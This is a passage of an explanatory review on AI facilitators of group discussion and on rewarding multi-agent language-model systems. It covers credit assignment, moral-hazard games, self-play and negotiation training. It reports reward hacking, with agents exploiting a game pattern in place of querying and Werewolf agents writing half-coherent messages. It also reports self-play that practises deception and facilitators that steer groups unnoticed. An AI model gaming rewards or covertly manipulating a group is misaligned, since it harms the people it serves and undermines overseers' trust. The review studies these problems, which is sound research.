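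Critics have mostly objected to the machine's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of these objections. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to be directed towards consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, an article on the Communications of the ACM blog, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Other systems have a different goal. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the machine with Polis, which lets people vote on statements and then maps where they disagree, without reducing the result to one text.

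Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), concedes that in large groups, optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little substance. It also accepts that people who never meet may miss out on building trust and empathy.

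The machine drafts the result, which gives it more opportunity to steer than a facilitator that only asks questions, but everybody can read, criticise and reject its draft. The influence of a facilitator in a live chat is spread over many small remarks, and participants in the charity task would have had no way of noticing that their group was giving 5.5 points less than similar groups.

### Can a facilitator be neutral?

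Some critics would say that no method can stop a facilitator from influencing a group, and that the group can only choose between different influences. A facilitator has to decide whom to call on, which remarks to repeat and when to move on. Each decision draws attention to some options and away from others, which affects what people choose. Staying silent also affects the outcome, because it leaves the discussion to whoever talks most.

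A facilitator can affect a group's decision and still be neutral. A chair who calls on people in alphabetical order will affect some decisions, but the order doesn't depend on what anyone is going to say. Similarly, a facilitator can be neutral between the coast and the mountains if it responds the same way to the same remarks about either. A developer can test this by giving it a transcript twice, the second time with "coast" and "mountains" swapped throughout. A neutral facilitator's messages should be the same except for that swap.

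This reply refutes the claim that all facilitators are equally partial, but a facilitator could pass the swap test and still favour certain kinds of options. Asking everybody for reasons favours options with reasons that are easy to state in public, which puts Imran at a disadvantage if his reason is money. Aiming for consensus favours compromises. Repeating unusual proposals, as the facilitators in the charity task apparently did, favours extremes. The swap test would miss these biases because the facilitator applies the same rule to every option.

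The remaining option is to let the members choose the rule. If they know that the facilitator asks everyone for reasons, and can tell it to stop, its influence is at least partly their own choice and so not fully steering. Tessler and colleagues propose something similar for the Habermas Machine. Its voting rule is visible, and they say a group could set it to give minorities more weight. They also suggest showing people the predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes. Giving members this kind of control is harder with a chat facilitator, because its written instructions leave most decisions to the model.

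A facilitator's influence also depends on who can see its messages. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 18 pairs of people hold video-call discussions with a voice agent that could subtly persuade them. When the agent was part of the shared call, people examined its contributions more critically, although their politeness also gave it more openings to persuade them. When they had to consult it in a private room, they tended to use it to support their own position, and they didn't notice its persuasion because it seemed to confirm what they already thought.

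The study is small, but it suggests a reason to prefer shared facilitators even where private ones work equally well. Participants in the hiring task rated the shared facilitator higher on all eight questions about it, and some who had a private one disliked not seeing what the others were told. If a message to the whole group is slanted, someone who disagrees can see it and object.

### What satisfied participants would teach an agent

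The facilitators in these three trials were all general models given written instructions, unlike the agents that researchers have trained by reinforcement learning to manage groups of people. A developer could also train a facilitator the way companies train ordinary assistants, with a reward based on how much participants liked it.

The reward would favour good summaries and frequent encouragement to contribute. People in the city task rated GPT-4o above the human facilitators for both, though neither kind of facilitator led to better decisions. The reward might also favour talking a lot. In the smaller charity study, participants preferred the facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which wrote more than 500 words in a five-minute discussion, to the one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote 226. Participants wrote the most when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the facilitator. The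 models differ in other ways, so length may not be why participants preferred the first two, but they clearly didn't rate them lower for writing more.

Satisfaction is still worth measuring. Participants complained about interruptions, repetition and being singled out, and a score for the decision alone would not reflect these complaints.

But people can only rate what they notice. Members of the city groups generally felt they had done well in every condition, although at least two thirds of the groups had chosen the wrong city. Someone who never hears about Eldoron's advantages has no reason to rate the facilitator lower for leaving them hidden. The same applies to steering, since participants don't know what they would have decided without it. In the charity task, those who lost out were also not in the chat, so a facilitator that left the Global Fund for Women 5.5 points worse off could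 get excellent ratings from everyone who was asked.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators trained on the group's results might behave differently from those tuned to individual preferences. A developer could reward correct decisions in tasks where the answer is known, such as the hiring task. The developer would need to choose the measure carefully, because an agent trained on the one Córdova and colleagues used could earn most of its reward by getting people to agree.

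## Rewarding one agent for a group's result

A developer might score a group's result with one of the welfare functions, or by checking whether the group chose the best candidate. Training needs a reward for each agent, but this score, G, is for the whole group. The simplest solution is a *team reward*, which gives every agent G. No agent can then gain by harming the group, but each learns little about what it did right. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent, or each message, contributed to the result.

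### Why a shared score teaches slowly

In a simple case, each agent in a group either does something useful, which adds 1 to G whatever the others do, or doesn't. At the start of training, they all choose at random, so G also varies with the other agents' choices. In a group of 10, an agent has to compare about 18 runs in which it acted usefully with 18 in which it didn't before a difference of 1 stands out from chance. In a group of 100, it needs about 200 of each.

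Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe this as a poor ratio of signal to noise that gets worse as the group grows. They want an agent's reward to be *factored*, meaning that whatever improves the agent's reward also improves G, and *learnable*, meaning that it depends mainly on the agent's own actions, so that the agent can detect its own effect. In general, no reward can be perfect in both respects. A team reward is perfectly factored but hard to learn from, whereas a rating of each message by the person who asked for it is easy to learn from but isn't factored, as Ruth's four-hundred-word answer about mountain towns showed.

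Their compromise is the *difference reward*:

D_i = G(with i) − G(without i)

Agent i's action does not affect G(without i). If the other agents' actions stay the same, changing i's action therefore changes D_i and G by the same amount, so the reward is factored. The subtraction also removes most of the noise. In the group of 100, it cancels the other 99 agents' contributions and leaves exactly 1 or 0, so an agent can see its effect in a single run.

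"Without i" needs a definition, because doing nothing is also an action. One version replaces the agent's action with a fixed default, such as silence. Another subtracts the average G over the actions the agent might have taken. Tumer and Wolpert tried both on a task in which each agent controlled one faulty measuring device and decided whether to include it in a set whose errors should cancel out. With 100 agents and 200 steps, agents given a team reward had trouble learning and did worse than a simple search. Agents whose reward subtracted the average did best, and their lead over the search increased as the group grew.

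### Two agents with the same fact

Suppose two agents have read the report on the failed seal. G is 1 if the team hears about the seal and 0 if it doesn't. If only one agent posts the fact, G would have been 0 without that agent, so the agent earns 1. If both post it, G would still have been 1 with either one removed, so each earns 0, although together they may have prevented an accident.

The *Shapley value* instead credits each agent with the amount it adds to G when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) explains this method for language-model agents. When both agents have the fact to post, whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each joins first in half of the orders, so each gets one half.

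*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the fairness properties that single out this way of dividing credit: equal contributors get equal credit, an agent that makes no difference gets none, and the credits add up to the total. Difference rewards lack the last property. They add up to 0 in the seal example, and would add up to 2 if the team needed two separate facts and each agent posted one.

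For training, the difference rewards of zero are more useful than the Shapley values of one half, because a second post of the same fact only gives people more to read. Suppose the effort of reading each message lowers G by 0.3. If the other agent is posting anyway, a duplicate lowers G from 0.7 to 0.4, so the agent that posts it gets a difference reward of −0.3. Its Shapley value is +0.2, the average of 0.7 and −0.3, so an agent trained to increase its Shapley value would learn to post duplicates. The Shapley value suits dividing a fixed payment among agents with different owners, but it can reward behavior that makes the group worse off. Difference rewards also have a weakness, because two agents that both earn −0.3 may both stop posting, and it can take further runs before one of them starts again.

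Exact Shapley values also require G for every possible subgroup, and ten agents have 1,024 subgroups. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes calculating exact values for small groups and estimating them from a random sample of orders for larger ones. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) calls its credit Shapley-based, but it treats the full calculation as intractable and uses the score with an agent minus the score without it. This is a difference reward, so it would give nothing to both agents that posted the failed test.

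### Rerunning the conversation

All of these credits depend on a run that never took place. The credit for an agent's message has to include how the message changed what others said later. Deleting the message from the transcript and scoring what remains would miss this effect, because the replies to the message would still be there.

If every participant is a program, a developer can rerun the rest of the conversation. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this one message at a time in *The Trace Is the State*. They return to the point just before a message, have the same agent write several alternatives, and let the other agents continue from each one to the end. Each alternative's credit is its average final score minus the average final score of the other alternatives.

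In a test of the method, two agents solved maths problems, one writing a plan and the other the solution. With 4 reruns, the method's ranking of alternative plans had a rank correlation of 0.69 with an estimate based on 16 reruns of each plan. This is close to the 0.73 between two of the 16-rerun estimates. A *critic*, a model that predicts the score without a rerun, reached only 0.29.

The two agents solved 82.8% of the problems in a standard test when trained on these credits, compared with 74.5% when trained on a shared score and 69.3% when trained with a critic. Those agents had to keep their answers short. In a second comparison that allowed longer answers, training on the new credits improved on the untrained model by 2.3 points across four tests, and training with a critic improved on it by 1.2. Only one model was trained per method, so this difference is weak evidence that the new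 credits work better than the critic.

The method also becomes less reliable in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the reruns in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives for the opening message the same way. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell so low mainly because the first message in the ten-agent chain hardly affected the final answer, so the alternatives led to nearly the same results. More reruns would help, but testing four alternatives with four reruns each at all ten points already takes 160 partial runs for one problem.

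Other methods need less computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) removes one agent and compares the results, with gains that vary across models and datasets. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates from past runs how much each agent's action adds to the score. It then samples how later agents would have responded to a different action, without scoring the new runs. On science questions, this method lost 17% less reward during training than the best similar method. The basic version assumes that contributions add up, which is false when two agents have the same fact, so Deshmukh and colleagues extended it to pairs of actions.

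None of these methods carries over easily to the planning chat. Chen and colleagues guarantee their estimate only if everything that affects how the conversation continues is either in the record or can be drawn afresh at random. The record of the chat doesn't contain Hanne's mood or what Ruth told Tomasz over lunch, and nobody can return Hanne to the moment before she read a message. A developer could replace the friends with simulated people, but the credit would be only as accurate as the simulation. The developer could also withhold some of the assistant's messages at random in many real groups. This would show what a kind of message is worth on average, but not whether the one about the cable car changed this group's mind.

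### When helping the group costs the helper

Even an agent that knows exactly what it contributes may have a reason not to contribute. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies this problem in groups of people. Each member chooses how much effort to make and, all else equal, prefers to make less. Others can't observe that effort directly.

Suppose four colleagues share their team's earnings equally. An hour spent checking the work costs a person 2 and adds 6 to the earnings. The group gains 4, but the person who checks receives only a quarter of the 6, which is 1.5, and ends up 0.5 worse off. If ΔY is what an effort adds to the earnings, c what it costs and α the member's share, then

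the effort is worthwhile for the group if ΔY > c, but for the member only if α × ΔY > c

Checking is worthwhile only for a colleague who gets more than a third of the earnings, and four people can't all get that much. Holmstrom showed that when members divide exactly what the team earns, no way of dividing it generally produces the best level of effort. His remedy is for somebody outside the team to run a scheme that doesn't always pay everything out. For example, the four might receive 6 each if the team earns the full 24, and nothing otherwise. A member who skips the check then saves 2 but loses 6. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) reports that such schemes work for members who don't mind risk, but not in general for those who do.

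A developer has an easier job than an employer because rewards are only numbers and needn't add up to a fixed total, so all four agents can receive the full 6. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) point out in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* that designers also have more freedom than regulators, since artificial agents have no earlier interests to work around. Moral hazard returns when an agent's reward combines its own results with a share of the group's. This could easily happen with a personal agent that serves only Imran, or with any agent that loses points for the time and computing power it uses.

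### Paying to warn a partner

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), a single-author preprint, turns this conflict into a game for language models. Each of two agents must choose an option in its own case. It can see how much each option is worth, but one option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Before choosing, each agent either answers a question of its own, worth 0.35 to it, or queries the other agent's case, which reduces its payoff by k. If it queries, it can post an anonymous warning. The team succeeds only if both agents choose the best safe option.

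To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that the team succeeded if the tested agent queried and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of it. Querying therefore gained the agent α and cost it 0.35 + k, which puts the point of indifference at

α* = 0.35 + k

With k = 0.10 and α = 0.30, the agent gains 0.30 and gives up 0.45, a loss of 0.15. The group gains 1 and gives up the same 0.45, so it is 0.55 better off. (The gain is 0.70 if one also counts what the partner earns for its own correct choice.)

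Five models each made 3,015 decisions at different costs and shares. Three of them switched to querying close to the predicted boundary:

| Share of decisions to query | Just below the boundary | At the boundary | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 68.9% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, mostly queried whatever the cost and share. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying left it worse off. It understood the payoffs, since all five models answered questions about them almost perfectly. In their explanations, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. Strangely, Opus 4.8 must have queried more often when the loss was larger, since it queried in 46.3% of all losing decisions but only 14.8% of those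 just below the boundary.

GPT-5.6 Sol cooperated more than Fable 5 in the full game, so it would be wrong to call Fable 5 the cooperative model and GPT-5.6 Sol the selfish one. In this game, two copies of a model played each other with equal shares and k = 0.10. GPT-5.6 Sol always queried and its teams always succeeded, while Fable 5 queried 26.7% of the time and its teams never succeeded. Equal shares put both agents above the boundary, but querying now benefits an agent only if its partner queries too. Each agent earns 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does, but an agent that queries alone loses 0.10. An agent therefore has to be more than 90% sure that its partner will query, and a model can fail to cooperate because it lacks that confidence rather than because it is selfish.

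### A perfect score without the queries

Malenfant then optimised the models' written instructions for the game's overall score, half of which depended on team success. The method, GEPA, has a model review its past games and scores and propose better instructions, without changing its weights. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, and its queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The agents had found that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one in these games, so they could take the second best. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to 0%. With its original instructions, Muse Spark succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of the changed games, so the games weren't too hard.

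Arguably, the optimisation worked correctly, since the team succeeded and avoided the penalty for querying. A difference reward computed on the same games would also have reinforced the shortcut, because a query adds nothing when the partner can already guess the answer. The fault lay in the training games, where a rule that happened to work did as well as finding out the answer.

Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, therefore changes the games as well as the credit. It creates several versions of each game in which everything the agents can see is identical but the unsafe options differ, so no rule based on appearances works in all of them. It then replays each version with and without the query:

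value of a query = G(run with the query) − G(best run without it)

An agent gets credit only if it queries in every version and this value is positive in every version. The credit is the smallest of these values.

Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 queried, passed on the warning and succeeded every time with CREDIT, whether the pattern was present, absent or reversed. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried 99% of the time in the original games, but its teams succeeded in only 42.2% of them, because warnings often didn't arrive or the partner didn't use them properly.

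The method requires the developer to know which hidden facts to vary, which is easy in a game with one unsafe option per case but hard in a project team. The optimised agents also kept querying when it no longer helped. In the games with the reversed pattern, Opus 4.8 queried every time, although no run with a query did better than the best run without one. The shortcut was gone, but Opus 4.8 had acquired a habit of querying whether or not the information was useful.

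### Six players and a shared risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests how far models' ordinary cooperation is also a habit. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

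A player who contributes a fair share of the target gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect 40 × (1 − p). A group that cares only about average payoffs therefore does better by reaching the target when p is above one half, and by contributing nothing when p is below it. In an earlier experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1.

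Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. When six copies of one model played together at all eleven risk levels from 0 to 1, they found:

| | Average contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
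| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

All the models except Grok 4.20 contributed about a fair share at every risk level above zero. Extreme caution might explain this, but it can't explain why four of the five contributed when there was no risk. Three models could mostly identify which strategy earned more at a given risk, but still contributed the same amount.

The wording of the prompt explains part of this. When the models were told that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4, but both still contributed a fair share at 10% risk. With this wording, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed much less at low risk than at high risk (7.7 units compared with 20.1).

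The models did respond to their partners, though not in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five scripted players who always contributed nothing, always 2, always 4, or roughly what the rest of the group had contributed in the previous round. The models played perfectly in 186 of these 1,000 games, and in all 186 a fair share happened to be the best choice. Claude Haiku and Gemini almost stopped contributing once the outcome was settled. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each contributed more than 11 further units after their partners' refusal to contribute had made the target unreachable.

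### One missing payment

Mixed groups were less robust than groups of copies of one model. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but when Huynh and colleagues replaced one player with Qwen3-235B, only 11 of 30 groups did. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so a group whose other players contributed exactly their fair share ended 2 units short. Groups of Claude Haiku contributed slightly more than necessary and could make up the shortfall.

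A difference reward would isolate the effect of that last payment. At p = 0.9, a group that reaches 120 keeps 120 units in total, while one that stops at 118 can expect to keep 12.2. The final 2 units are worth 107.8 to the group. At zero risk, the same payment would earn −2. This reward would teach an agent to respond to the level of risk, which the models mostly failed to do.

Rewarding agents for doing better than their teammates would have the opposite effect. Everyone in a group faces the same risk of catastrophe, so whoever contributes less ends up with more on average, unless catastrophe is certain. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents tend to copy whoever earns more. In a population of six, all in one group, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, and at p = 0.9 groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of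 30 with randomly mixed groups, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A developer who keeps the highest-earning agent from each group could end up with agents that let their groups fail.

### Is a cooperative default a defect?

Huynh and colleagues measure the models against the choice that earns the player most, and by that standard a fixed habit of cooperating is a failure. That standard is doubtful for an agent meant to serve a group. Suppose the other five players each contribute their 20 units and the risk is 30%. If the sixth contributes nothing, it can expect to keep 28 units instead of 20, but the group can expect to keep only 98 instead of 120. This is Holmstrom's problem again, because an agent that adapted perfectly to its own payoff would leave the group worse off than one that cooperated out of habit.

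A default can also protect a group against errors of judgement. The players in this game knew the exact risk, but a real team seldom does. An agent that calculates whether to help can miscalculate or believe someone who plays down the danger. If the average risk is above one half, always contributing a fair share is better than never contributing, even for an agent that can't tell one case from another. Other members can also base their plans on an agent that reliably does its part.

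Contributing at zero risk or after the outcome is settled is still a defect, because it leaves the contributor worse off and helps nobody. It also shows that contributions needn't come from concern for the group. Partners can also exploit an agent that contributes generously by default. When grouped with five Grok 4.20 players, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units and let them make up the difference.

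The default also depends on the user's instructions, so other group members can't rely on it as a safeguard. The sentence about the player's own payoff more than halved Qwen3-235B's average contribution at low and high risk, from 18.4 to 8.2, although Claude Haiku and Gemini still contributed a fair share at both levels.

A more defensible default would be for the agent to contribute its share only while its contribution can still affect the outcome. Claude Haiku and Gemini already come close to this with scripted partners, so it doesn't seem to require much strategic skill. This default doesn't settle whom the agent should cooperate with. Among Huang and colleagues' three sellers, an agent that reliably did its part for the group would have helped keep prices high for customers.

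## Training in simulated groups and testing with people

Once a developer has settled on a reward, the agent needs groups to practise in, and groups of people are too slow for most of the training. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on up to 50 million rounds of a cooperation game. People took about 26 minutes to play a session of 15 rounds, so human groups playing one after another would have needed nearly 170 years.

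Researchers therefore train agents in simulated groups. When the agent's job is to talk, the other members are usually copies of the same language model. When its job is to share out money or recommend connections, researchers have simulated the other members with models fitted to records of how people behaved, then tested the trained agent in new groups of people. Three recent projects that train agents to talk in groups did not test them in groups of people.

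### One model in every role

In *self-play*, copies of one model take all the roles and learn from the result. This is how programs taught themselves to play Go better than any person. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, adapted self-play to group conversation with a method called OMAR:

1. The developer describes a scene and gives each participant a role and a goal.
2. The model writes one message for each participant, based on that participant's role and the conversation so far. All participants speak at the same time.
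3. The program adds these messages to the shared conversation, and everyone speaks again.
4. When the conversation ends, each participant receives one reward.
5. An algorithm makes the model more likely to write messages like those that earned high rewards, in whichever role it wrote them.

The last step is difficult because the algorithm has only one number with which to evaluate every word a participant wrote. It uses *advantages*, which estimate how much better things went than a critic model predicted. The usual method treats the conversation as one long string of words and passes the final reward back through all of them, so the estimates get noisier as the conversation gets longer.

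OMAR calculates advantages in two stages. It first treats each turn as a single step and calculates an advantage for it. The final reward is discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each turn back from the last, so the first of five turns gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the reward that the last one gets. OMAR then treats each turn's advantage as a reward at the end of that turn and repeats the calculation for the words within the turn.

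This makes training more stable, but unlike a difference reward, it doesn't show what a message caused, because OMAR never replays the conversation with a different message. If the buyer in a negotiation suddenly becomes generous, the seller's last remark may get credit for it.

### Two speakers and a judge

Jiang and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two characters talk. Each has a background, a secret and a goal. In one scenario, a seller wants $2.00 a pound for her apples and a shopkeeper wants to pay $1.50. The model began by imitating example conversations and then practised on about 3,200 scenarios, with up to five turns for each character.

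GPT-5 scored each character on seven criteria, and the combined score was that character's reward. Three criteria, including progress towards the goal, ran from 0 to 10. Financial benefit and the relationship between the characters ran from −5 to 5, and penalties for revealing secrets or breaking social rules went down to −10.

In the final test, the trained model held 100 conversations with its untrained version. It did moderately better on the criteria used in training, and also did better than a model trained with a separate reward for each message. Its lead was larger on five criteria not used in training, such as empathy and willingness to compromise. In the apple scenario, it offered $1.80 a pound with delivery if the shopkeeper bought in bulk.

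Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that collaborative behaviour can emerge from competing goals without direct supervision. But the goals competed less than this suggests, because the reward already favoured compromise. A seller who gets $1.80 and keeps a good relationship with the shopkeeper may score higher than one who insists on $2.00 and sells nothing. A version of GPT-5 also judged the final test, so the model may partly have learned to produce responses that GPT-5 rates highly. The comparison with the untrained model doesn't separate the effect of self-play from that of the example conversations.

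The seller's reward measures how well things went for the seller. It takes account of the shopkeeper only where the relationship or social rules are at stake, and it does not score what the two achieved together. Two people are also too few to test much of what makes groups difficult, since nobody can be outvoted and it is always clear whom a message is for.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that simultaneous speech is another limitation. An agent that has to speak at every turn can't learn when to stay silent, and it can't answer a remark until everybody has spoken again. If this training affects timing at all, it probably reinforces models' existing habit of speaking too early.

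### Winning at Werewolf

The same researchers also trained a smaller Qwen model on Werewolf, a game usually played by six or nine people. The werewolves know each other and try to pass as villagers, while the villagers try to work out who the werewolves are. The players vote to eliminate somebody after each round. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1, or 0.75 if they had been eliminated earlier, and the losers received 0.

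This is close to a team reward, but the reduction can give players a slight incentive to act against their team's interests. Suppose a werewolf's team has a 60% chance of winning if she survives, and a 75% chance if she draws suspicion away from the others and leaves the game early. The sacrifice would help the team, but her expected reward would fall from 0.60 to about 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75).

With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Jiang and colleagues also found that werewolves who survived concealed their identity in 59% of their interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier, and misdirected votes in 43%, compared with 26%. Deception was therefore associated with survival, but these figures don't show that training increased it, because they don't compare trained players with untrained ones.

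Training may well have taught the model to manipulate, because the reward favours a werewolf who steers the group into eliminating an innocent player. Villagers practised the more welcome skill of detecting deception, and those who survived recognised it in 51% of interactions, compared with 34% for those eliminated. But self-play trains the same model on both sides, so a developer who wants an agent that can spot manipulation in a group also gets one that has practised it.

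Jiang and colleagues had trouble with *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. One side always wins Werewolf, so half-coherent messages can earn the full reward if the other side plays just as badly. The models often repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages. The researchers took three measures against this:

- The model first imitated games played by human experts.
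- GPT-5 checked whether each message was natural, somewhat reasoned and properly formatted. A message that failed couldn't earn credit from a win.
- The researchers stopped training when many messages failed the check or the model became unstable.

Training easily failed without these measures. The abstract's claim that social intelligence can emerge "without human supervision" is therefore too strong, since the model started from human games and another model checked every message.

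### When any agreement beats none

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to resolve conflicts of values. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,100 dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator, and 25 pairs of opposing outlooks, such as minimising cost and maximising quality. Two copies of a Qwen model then discussed a dilemma from opposing outlooks. One copy was learning while the other stayed fixed during the discussion. Both had instructions to stay true to their own outlook and take account of the other's.

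After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. If they agreed within seven turns, the learning copy wrote up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5. Otherwise, the reward was 0.

The algorithm compared eight attempts at each dilemma:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / (their standard deviation)

Suppose seven attempts earn 4 points each and one ends without agreement. The average is 3.5, so each success gets an advantage of about 0.4 and the failure gets about −2.5. The model learns to avoid whatever led to the failure, which changes how it negotiates but not how it writes up the result.

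On 100 new dilemmas, GPT-5.2 compared the results with those of the untrained model and of a model trained for the same kind of score without negotiation. The table leaves out cases where its preference changed with the order of the answers:

| Comparison | Resolved the conflict better | Better by the training score's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to negotiate, against untrained | 63.0% | 62.2% |
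| Trained alone, against untrained | 41.8% | 58.0% |
| Trained to negotiate, against trained alone | 72.8% | 51.4% |

The second row shows that training the model on its own brought it closer to the intended values but made it worse at resolving conflicts, which supports the case for training agents in groups. However, the test dilemmas resembled the negotiation training, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues have not yet separated the effect of negotiating from the effect of seeing so many dilemmas.

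The trained model also agreed faster, after 1.64 rounds on average instead of 2.07. The paper points out that this may mean premature compromise. The reward doesn't discourage this, because even the worst agreement scores at least as high as no agreement. A person who refuses an unfair deal, or an engineer who won't agree to ship an unsafe pump, would score 0.

The reward scores a solution for "Collective Agency", an ideal from the team's earlier work that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. It doesn't measure how well the solution suits either party, so the judge could give a high score to the text of a solution in which one side gives up everything. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. Nobody represented the prisoner in the negotiation. The trained model recommended guiding the client to confess voluntarily and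 wrote that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", but that depends on the client agreeing. The judge still preferred this answer to the untrained model's.

### A reward for the whole conversation

In *MASCOT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a group of agents that keep one person company or help with their work. A user who describes a bad day might hear from three agents with different characters. The researchers first trained these agents to stay in character. They then trained a *director*, a model that decides which agent speaks next and what that agent should try to do, such as celebrating a small success the user mentioned. The director itself doesn't speak to the user.

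To train the director, they stop a simulated conversation at a random point and have the director write several alternative instructions. The conversation continues from each one to the end, with another language model playing the user. The reward is

(score for the instruction and the whole conversation) + 1 if different characters contributed, or − 1 if not

The score comes from a reward model trained on GPT-4o's ratings of pairs of conversations. It gives higher scores to conversations that are coherent, relevant and free of repetition. As in Chen and colleagues' reruns, all the alternatives start from the same point, so the director isn't rewarded for a conversation that was already going well.

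The reward for the whole conversation seems to have contributed less than training the individual agents. Without the director's training, and with a random speaking order, the average score for social contribution fell only from 71.3 to 70.1, though the agents repeated each other more. The score for empathetic support fell from 72.8 to 65.1 without the individual training.

Wang and colleagues also asked 40 people to compare exchanges from MASCOT with those from two other systems. The raters preferred MASCOT's in about 69% of judgements against each. This is better evidence than ratings from another model, but the raters only read the exchanges, and a conversation that reads well may not help the user who is in it.

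A score for coherence and variety would also not capture what went wrong in the planning chat. The conversation could score highly if all four friends contributed, nobody repeated a point, and the discussion of cabins flowed smoothly, even though Hanne had given up on the coast. MASCOT avoids this problem because it serves one person, and its agents have no interests of their own to reconcile.

### A rule that people voted for

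Google DeepMind had developed a way to train agents for groups of people a few years earlier. Researchers first record people playing a game and build simulated players that behave like them. They train an agent in groups of these players, then test it with people who have never interacted with it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues used this method in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) to train an agent that divides money.

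In their game, four players each have some coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60% and is then divided among the players. If the shares are equal, each coin put into the fund returns 0.4 coins to every player. The contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total, so everyone is tempted to let the others contribute. In most groups, one player had more coins than the rest.

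The simulated players were neural networks that imitated people's contributions and also how they voted between two ways of dividing the fund. The agent's reward was the number of votes it won. In the test, people played ten rounds under the agent's rule and ten under a rival, and then voted on which they wanted to play again:

| Rival way of dividing the fund | Votes for the agent's rule |
|---|---|
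| Equal shares | 66% |
| In proportion to the coins contributed | 61% |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 55% |
| Chosen by people trained for the task and paid by the vote | 63% |
| Chosen by an agent trained with selfish, rational players | 57% |

The agent's rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they put in, which helped those with few coins. But a player who gave less than about half got almost nothing back. The rule's lead over its strongest rival disappeared in the most unequal groups, where one player had ten coins and the others had four or two each. It won 47% of the votes there, so voters may well have been evenly split.

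The last row shows why the simulated players had to resemble people. The agent trained with rational players gave most of the money to the three poorer players, which is a sensible way to win a majority when players care only about their own earnings. The human player with the most coins responded by contributing very little, which left less for everyone. When all four players had the same number of coins, the two agents did equally well.

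The vote was hard to manipulate. If three of the four players voted for one rule, the group had a 75% chance of playing under it in the final round. This worked like drawing a name and letting that player choose, so nobody had a reason to vote against their own preference.

A reward based on votes serves the majority, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a tyranny of the majority. Their game limits this risk because the poorer players need the richer player's contributions. A minority with nothing the others need, or people without a vote, would lack this protection. The researchers suggest adding safeguards for minorities to the reward, like those in many countries' laws.

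### Who should be connected to whom

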